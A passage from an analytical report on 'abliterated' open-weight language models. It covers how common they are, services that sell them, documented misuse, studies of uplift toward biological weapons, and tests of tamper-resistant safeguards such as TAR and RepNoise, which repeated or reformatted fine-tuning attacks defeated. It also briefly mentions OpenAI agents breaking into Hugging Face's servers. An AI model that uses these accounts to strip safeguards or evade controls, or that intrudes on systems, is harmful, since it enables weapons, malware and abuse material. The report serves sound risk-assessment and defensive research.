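| WXXI News | May 2026 | Entries for abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
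| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, according to its author | Over 3,500 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Entries advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

The counts use different definitions, so they do not form a single rising series. But the tenfold increase in abliterated models and the monthly rates each use a consistent definition, and both show rapid growth.

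Many models in circulation are also less thoroughly stripped than BadLlama was. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of 84 uncensored models, which answered 69% of them on average, compared with 23% for ordinary models. BadLlama answered about 98% of the requests in AdvBench on the first attempt. The two sets of requests were different, but a gap this large suggests that amateur results vary a good deal.

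### Stronger models and shorter delays

Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of stripped models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer. Roughly 30% of all the models they counted came from Meta's Llama family, and about as many came from Alibaba's Qwen.

People also strip much stronger models. In September 2026 Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it through three tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on each test and the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability and thought people would likely use such models to cause real harm. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but its measurements agree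 with what Palisade and others had found on older models. A company was already selling access to a stripped GLM-5.3.

Stripped copies also now appear sooner after a model's release. Tech Against Terrorism put the average delay at more than 24 days in 2024 and less than three days in 2026, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. Copies advertised as abliterated appeared within a day of one Alibaba model's release. Weidmann claimed to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes. A developer that finds a serious problem after release therefore has almost no time to withdraw the weights before altered copies spread.

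Withdrawing a stripped copy does not help much either. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues reported that other copies remained available elsewhere.

### The Financial Times and Alice test

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested stripped models with Alice, a company that does safety evaluations for AI developers. The newspaper used Weidmann's tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

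Volkov had already removed refusals within minutes in 2024, but he was a researcher comparing several technical methods, while the Financial Times used a tool that anyone could download. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that the task had once required someone better informed and more persistent, and that it was now much easier for an average person.

The newspaper gave examples of answers but did not report the share of requests each model answered or any expert check of whether the answers were correct. The test is good evidence that an outsider can easily remove refusals, but weak evidence of how dangerous the resulting models are.

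Google replied that abliteration was a known technical challenge for all open models and that it evaluated its models before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the tool's code, said it bans material that directly supports attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community.

### Companies that sell access

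Some companies run stripped models on their own servers and charge for access, so their customers need neither a powerful computer nor a removal tool. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a service based on GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and attracted wide press coverage in September. The company presents it as a tool for security testing. Its co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders needed to imitate attackers to move as fast as possible, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A security team might, for example, use such a model to write a realistic attack on its own systems, a task an ordinary assistant would often refuse.

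Some security companies found stripped models useful for advanced testing, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models instead. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to do harm.

A spokesperson said the service would not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can also add their own restrictions. But TechCrunch found that the service complied with requests for code to steal saved passwords and for help growing a dangerous pathogen, which are not obviously requests that only defenders would make.

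In October the company released a cheaper version based on a DeepSeek model (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). It advertised that it kept no record of customers' questions or the model's answers. Without records, the company can do little to investigate a customer afterwards, so it gives up much of the control that comes with running a model on its own servers. In September it also lacked robust identity checks, so it had no reliable way of knowing whether a customer was a defender.

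Other companies sell unrestricted models for general use. Venice.ai offers them alongside mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4. It commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model from a well-known developer of uncensored models and reported a refusal rate of 2.2%. Garcia and colleagues found 73 compressed copies of that model on Hugging Face, so the commercial product had quickly become available for free.

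### What people use them for

The models' descriptions suggest that sex is a far more common purpose than crime. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for erotic and other adult role play, and 413 for attacking computer systems. They also confirmed that 52 websites used uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some offered more than one kind of service.

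Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 GitHub projects built on stripped models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. GPT-5 classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, and the researchers called the rest ambiguous because people could use them for harmless or harmful purposes. Lin and colleagues had earlier reviewed 229 projects by hand. They judged 14 of them (6%) malicious, all for adult role play or storytelling, and most of the others benign. The studies used different definitions and the later one covered more recent projects, but the gap between 6% and 25% shows how much the result depends on who classifies the projects.

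The supply of stripped models is a poor measure of how much people use them. In both percentages, a project with one user counts as much as one with thousands, and the projects in the later study had received an average of only about seven "stars", GitHub's sign of approval. The number of new projects also began to rise sharply in mid-2025, before the surge in stripped models, and Garcia and colleagues linked the rise to software that made models easier to run.

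NCITE, a University of Nebraska at Omaha research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, has also studied abliterated models and demonstrated some to members of the House in April 2026. It found that they outnumbered models on Hugging Face stripped by other methods, which is again evidence about supply. Samuel Hunter, its director of academic research, told NPR that he worried most that the models' cheerful encouragement of violent plans might push an isolated person further. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence he described came from trying the models, not from studying people who used them.

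People have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Hunter suggested that police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Gade had proposed using stripped models to find out what a model knows. Many others find refusals annoying. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. Weidmann argued to NPR that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that restricting such models would concentrate power.

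Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not treat "abliterated" as another word for "harmful". He cited his company's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Closed models treated the investigators' questions as an attempted attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models. The example shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but not that defenders need stripped models, because Jernite did not say that anyone had removed refusals from the models his company used.

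### Documented crimes and attacks

The best-documented misuse involves sexual content about children. Lin and colleagues examined Muah.AI, an adult role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The service ran uncensored versions of Mistral and Llama 3 under other names, and had hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. It prohibited these scenarios and had begun removing them, but some users looked for ways around the rules.

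In the one clear extremist case, a self-described Nazi turned a stripped model into a chatbot and sold access for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Tech Against Terrorism, which found the chatbot, reported no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied. NPR described a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but nobody seems to have confirmed the claim or identified the model.

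By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded about 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which someone had used AI, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was the car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. A member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT, a closed service whose refusals have not been removed, and YouTube for research. The recorded cases are evidence about stripped models only where the records identify one.

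Stripped models would refuse such people less often. All 13 that Tech Against Terrorism tested failed its October benchmark, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Failure alone means little, because one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, and 81 of the 134 models ranked failed. The scores are more informative, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 97 out of 100 before abliteration to about 3 afterwards.

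Evidence from cybercrime is harder to interpret, because sellers call any permissive service "uncensored". In September 2026, Markovic reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos had found a subscription chatbot on a hacking forum that could write malware. This alone does not show that the chatbot ran on a stripped model. Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that another subscription service marketed to criminals was reselling access to xAI's closed model Grok with a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Most of the 32 advertised applications, and others explained how to build one.

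The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days observing open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. They found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the safeguards, according to *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. They could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of these instructions could enable harm. That figure covers ordinary open models as well as stripped ones, and it doesn't show that any of them were used for a crime. The study did not cover models on computers that outsiders could not reach.

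Private use is the main obstacle to all of this research. A stripped model on a home computer leaves no record with its developer, while a ChatGPT account may leave one that police can obtain, so known cases probably overrepresent closed models. Few documented attacks have involved stripped models, which is some evidence that such attacks were rare up to October 2026, but investigators could easily have missed a model that someone downloaded, used offline and deleted.

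## Studies of whether a stripped model helps people do harm

Records of real attacks contain little evidence about stripped models, but experiments can test how much these models help attackers. A stripped model answers harmful requests, but an answer helps an attacker only if it is correct, the attacker could not easily have found it elsewhere, and the attacker can act on it. Most studies of this question are about biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill many people. These studies tested models from August 2025 or earlier and found that they helped modestly at most.

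### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. One way to express it is as a ratio:

uplift = P(success with the model) / P(success without it)

If 10% of people succeed with the web alone and 15% with the web and a model, the uplift is 1.5. A model that answers every question can still have an uplift of 1, because the same answers are on the web or because people fail for other reasons.

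Marginal risk is the risk a released model adds to what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. It depends on more than uplift, because a model can also affect how many people make an attempt:

expected successes = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing open-weight models around this idea. For each kind of misuse, an assessor has to answer six questions:

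1. What is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could new or improved defences deal with the addition?
6. What does the assessment assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right but does not by itself demonstrate an increased risk. They rated the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers and defenders had used tools for this for years. They rated it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and had already caused documented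 harm. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

BadLlama's marginal risk also depends on whether it is compared with web search, the original Llama 2-Chat or the uncensored models already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues added that nobody should assume a closed model is a safe alternative, since its safeguards can fail too.

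### A stripped Llama 2 and a pandemic virus

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) tested a stripped Llama 2 in a hackathon where 17 people pretended to be bioterrorists. Most of the researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, tried to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because it had killed tens of millions of people but would probably not cause a severe pandemic today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

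Each participant made the same kind of request to two models, the original Llama 2-Chat 70B and a publicly available uncensored version that had cost about $200 to make. They could also search the web. The researchers told participants to make their bad intentions obvious so that the original model could stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards, which would refuse any openly malicious request.

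The original model almost always refused, and the uncensored one nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, although one came very close. Several had learned that someone with the right laboratory skills could obtain it. All but one found the uncensored model much more helpful. Both models invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

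Where participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the uncensored model for it themselves and got it every time. They also reported that the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers were wrong, and a novice would know neither.

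Gopal and colleagues argued that future, more capable models would be able to guide people to biological weapons. They also argued that anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights, so publishing the weights of such models would spread this ability however good the safeguards were. They wrote that releasing current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good. The hackathon supports the claim about removing safeguards, which the Palisade papers and Shadow Alignment had already supported, but it could not test the forecast about future models.

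### The missing comparison with web search

Every participant in the hackathon used both models and no group worked with web search alone, so the experiment measured how much the refusals withheld, not how much the model added to the web. To measure both, a study would need separate groups with the web alone, the web and the original model, and the web and the stripped model. Comparing the two model groups would show the effect of the refusals, and comparing the stripped-model group with the web-only group would show the uplift.

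The forum essay *Propaganda or Science* set out two tests for evidence that a model helps people make weapons. A study should show that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lack of this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. The essay compared biological weapons with atomic bombs, for which the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. It applied the tests to the sources used in a policy paper on open models and concluded that none provided good evidence.

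Invented numbers can illustrate how much the second test matters. Suppose 80% of determined people could find the necessary information on the web, and 1% of those could then do the laboratory work. Overall, 0.8% would succeed. A model that gave everyone the information would raise this to 1%, while one that only doubled people's chances in the laboratory would raise it to 1.6%. If people can already find most of what they need, a model adds more risk by helping with the practical work than by answering questions about it.

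In an online discussion, one of the hackathon paper's authors accepted much of the criticism. The author agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered and rejected this beforehand. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. A second author was unsure how Llama 2 compared with Google, because the model could mislead people as well as help them.

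Neither author gave up the argument about future models. The paper had already answered the objection that everything is on the web by pointing out that people use language models even for things they could look up, because a model saves them the search and explains what they don't understand. It added that how easy a task looks affects whether people attempt it. This is plausible, and most uplift studies don't consider how many people try. But the argument only gives a reason to expect uplift, and measuring its size requires a comparison with web search.

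### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a language model. The participants were experts who played malicious groups planning a biological attack, according to RAND's newsletter about the study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

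The study is weaker evidence about stripped models than about ordinary ones, because the teams used models with their safeguards in place. When the researchers noticed that teams were struggling to get useful help, they added a team skilled at jailbreaking, whose plan scored highest of the 15. With only one such team, it is unclear whether the jailbreaks or the people made the difference, but its score is a reason not to assume that the main result would hold for a model without refusals.

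In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that neither RAND's study nor another recent experiment was conclusive, and that researchers should use them mainly to design better ones. RAND had recruited 15 groups of three people, so its study could detect only a large effect and does not rule out a smaller one. Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND study and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI as finding that models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting information. They added that information might not be the main barrier to an attack. Since both studies tested planning and research on paper, neither could show whether a model helps with the practical work.

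### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the web alone or the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from.

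The participants worked on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

| Outcome | Web and models | Web alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
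| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but too few people finished for the difference to mean much. If two more people with models had completed the sequence, their group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

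The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that they tracked, more participants reached the step with language models than without. Participants with language models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The results on partial progress fairly consistently suggest some benefit, though much of this analysis was exploratory.

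The models were least useful for specific technical questions, and often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

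This trial is much better evidence on uplift than the hackathon or the RAND exercise, and it is evidence that access to a leading model in mid-2025 did not turn a novice into a competent virologist. In 2023, Anthropic predicted that within two to three years, models without safeguards might considerably help people misuse biology. The trial took place about two years later and measured a smaller effect, although its interval is too wide to rule out a doubling.

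The trial used closed models with the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, switched off, rather than stripped models. Such laboratory questions also look innocent, so refusals probably mattered little. Since the closed models of the time were generally stronger than the open ones, a stripped open model from mid-2025 would probably not have helped these novices much more.

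Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial's result as a worst-case estimate, because models improve, people get better at using them, and developers build tools that make them easier to use in a laboratory. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks. A real attacker would have to do more, but might also have more training, time or help from other people. The participants were paid and did not choose their project, so the trial could not show whether a model would lead more people to attempt an attack.

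The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, partly funded the trial. Its representative sat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The BadLlama team had criticised Meta for testing only unmodified models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years, after testing altered versions of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

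In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) started from the premise that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, citing Shadow Alignment as part of the evidence. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost nothing, without damaging its abilities. They then went further than Palisade and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

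OpenAI wanted to know whether this attacker could bring the model to the level the company calls "High". In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below High.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" capability level in either field.

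The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models already available from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability beyond that of existing open models.

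In computer security, the additional training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor planning and time management, not from a lack of specialist knowledge. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In biology, the original model refused a substantial share of questions on only one of OpenAI's four tests, because the questions in the others looked harmless.

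Removing refusals, as BadLlama did, matters most for openly harmful requests. A person who breaks a harmful project into ordinary technical questions may get much the same help from a model that still refuses. The model's abilities then limit how much help the person gets. Closed models have the same weakness, although their providers can look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If so, the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models and understates the risk they already posed. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what someone might get by jailbreaking o3. That version was never public. If jailbreaking the public o3 recovers only part of what that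 version can do, then gpt-oss gave attackers more additional capability than the comparison suggests.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release also misses how risk can build up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. No single release adds much, but after ten of them the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and recommended that developers consider absolute risk too. They expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level.

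### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI's staff ran the test, and the results contributed to the company's decision to release its own product. OpenAI said it had asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the fine-tuning, because that takes a lot of resources.

One of the assessors was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones, including a check on how much of the model's failure came from refusals and how much from lack of ability.

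OpenAI only partly followed the other urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but cannot check how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

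OpenAI limited the review to recommendations the company could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an earlier draft, and said its conclusions had not changed.

METR also pointed out that the test did not cover the possibility that a biology company with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result. Others could then build on that version at almost no cost. The capability of the best altered version in circulation may therefore depend on the resources of the best-funded developer who publishes one, not those of the person who misuses it.

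Even with these gaps, this was a far more relevant test than anything in Meta's paper on Llama 2. It measured what a determined person could turn the weights into and compared the result with other models they could use. It did not measure uplift directly, because the researchers tested models and not people. This matters because, in the laboratory trial, high scores on biology tests did not translate into much success in lab work.

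### What closed models suggest about later stripped ones

Open models tend to match earlier closed ones after a delay. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, roughly four months after o3, and the fine-tuned version scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. If such delays persist, testing today's best closed model gives early warning of what a stripped open model will be able to do. That warning was already fairly serious in July 2025, when OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High capability in biology.

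The four-month delay comes from comparing two models from one company, so it is not a general measure. The open model, gpt-oss, had also received extra training with OpenAI's best in-house methods, and someone who only removed the refusals would have had a weaker model. The gap depended on the subject too, since gpt-oss stayed behind o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests and on all of its computer security tests.

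Equal scores also don't mean equal danger. OpenAI judges whether to treat a model as High from tests, threat models and safeguards together, so the rating doesn't measure what novices can do with the model. That same summer, the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained only modestly from the leading models they used. A delay also gives defenders some time to prepare, and how well they use it is one of the questions in Kapoor and colleagues' framework.

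*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That is a sensible priority, but an open model well behind the leaders can still add risk because a stripped copy is outside the provider's controls. Open models should therefore be compared with what an attacker can get from a closed model, rather than with everything that model can do.

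The same paper notes that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools. For example, Anthropic's refusal rates for a stripped GLM-5.3 in September 2026 show that a strong recent model had lost its safeguards, but not how much better a person would do with it than with a web browser.

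## Tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

In their paper on the 70B model, Lermen and colleagues considered whether developers could make a model that resists hostile fine-tuning. They knew of no technique that could provably remove dangerous abilities from a language model without damaging the rest of it. As a more modest goal, they suggested a guarantee that a model would withstand LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank.

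A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection designed to survive changes to a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. A test therefore has to measure how much work an attacker would need to do to remove the safeguard.

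### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed making a model a poor starting point for one harmful task while keeping it useful for others. A pretrained model normally saves an attacker work because it learns new tasks from a few examples. They measured this advantage as

E = max M( f(θ, D) ) − max M( f(θᵣ, D) )

Here θ is the released model, θᵣ is a model of the same design with random weights, D is the attacker's set of examples, f is a method of training on them, and M is the resulting performance on the harmful task. Each maximum covers all the training methods the attacker has the resources to try. If the released model reaches 80% and the random one 60%, E is 20 points. For an ideal self-destructing model, E is zero or less, so the attacker does no better starting from the released model than from random weights.

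The experiment used BERT-tiny, a language model far smaller than Llama 2, and a collection of professional biographies. The model had to still be able to identify a person's profession but not their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random model could learn to identify gender from 10 examples. Training repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to identify gender, then adjusted the original weights to make that attack less successful.

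The attacker tried 50 combinations of training settings, each with up to 1,000 steps (weight updates). The blocked model did about as well at identifying gender as the random one, however many examples the attacker had. An older method that removed information about gender without simulating an attacker had no apparent effect once fine-tuning began. The blocked model still identified professions well, but the defence had trained it directly on that task. The experiment did not test whether the model could still learn other useful tasks.

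A developer using this method has to name the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Lermen and colleagues doubted that the method would work for a general model like Llama 2, and noted that it needed a lot of computing power.

### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly aimed to suppress knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. They measured this knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge close to dangerous subjects, not the dangerous information itself. Random guessing scores 25% on the benchmark.

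The method starts with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's activations when it processes text on the restricted subject. This lowers the WMDP score, but a little fine-tuning restores it. TAR then strengthens the safeguard by training at two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. At the outer level, the program measures how much the attacked copy knows and changes the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. The outer level minimises

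λ₁ · average of L_TR( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, averaged over different simulated attacks. It is low when the attacked copy performs badly on the restricted subject. The second term is low when the unattacked model processes harmless text much as it did before. The two λ's weight the terms.

It is very difficult to calculate exactly how changing the original weights would alter the result of a 64-step attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights. If lowering a weight in the attacked copy would make that copy worse at the restricted subject, TAR lowers the same weight in the original.

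The choice of loss made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's errors, it learned to make them explode in the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. They switched to rewarding uncertainty in the attacked copy, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The sum is over every possible next token t, and H is highest when the copy gives them all the same probability. With this loss, the defence eventually worked against the simulated attacker at every step.

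Tamirisa and colleagues then tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

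With RMU, the best-known earlier method, the biology score was 64.9% after the same attacks, so RMU had lost most of its effect. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points on the parts of the MMLU exam unrelated to each restricted subject, a loss large enough for users to notice. In BadLlama's companion paper, removing refusals changed the score by one point.

TAR did much less to protect refusals, which the BadLlama team had removed. Across five fine-tuning attacks, an ordinary Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to an average of 72.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers acknowledged that TAR's resistance to LoRA and similar methods varied, which is a serious gap because LoRA was already a standard way to fine-tune large models.

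### When the same test gives a different answer

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had published. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. Its developers, Domenic Rosati and colleagues, reported that a protected Llama 2-Chat 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

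The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times. At two of the training settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can keep the best result. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

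1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts. Averaging the five results would make the defence look fairly strong.

TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its developers' own attacks on the biology model, two of which had originally failed completely. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60% on WMDP, close to the original Llama 3. A standard training program made the attacks more reliable than the developers' own, as did small changes to the training settings. Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. If so, the final method still had part of the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove by changing the loss.

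The developers also reported their results in a way that hid the weakness. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the main table averaged over 28 attacks, and 20 of the 28 in biology were variations of one type of fine-tuning on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, but an attacker who chose one of those two would get 70%.

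That version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. A version that cites Qi and colleagues' critique, and thanks several of them for useful discussions, claims resistance to only hundreds of steps. The developers seem to have accepted at least part of the criticism.

Changing the test format also changed the result. The first published TAR model for biology scored about 25% in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers, the same model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version did not have this problem but often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense.

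The second version had other side effects. Its school mathematics score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its programming score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects. On one set, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, probably because the new training had weakened the model's ordinary refusals. The general-knowledge exam used in the original paper showed only a small part of this damage.

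Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences had removed any knowledge, since fine-tuning on unrelated material should not restore knowledge that has been removed. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training the TAR model on the text it was supposed to retain largely restored its WMDP score. Both defences had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

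### Deep Ignorance

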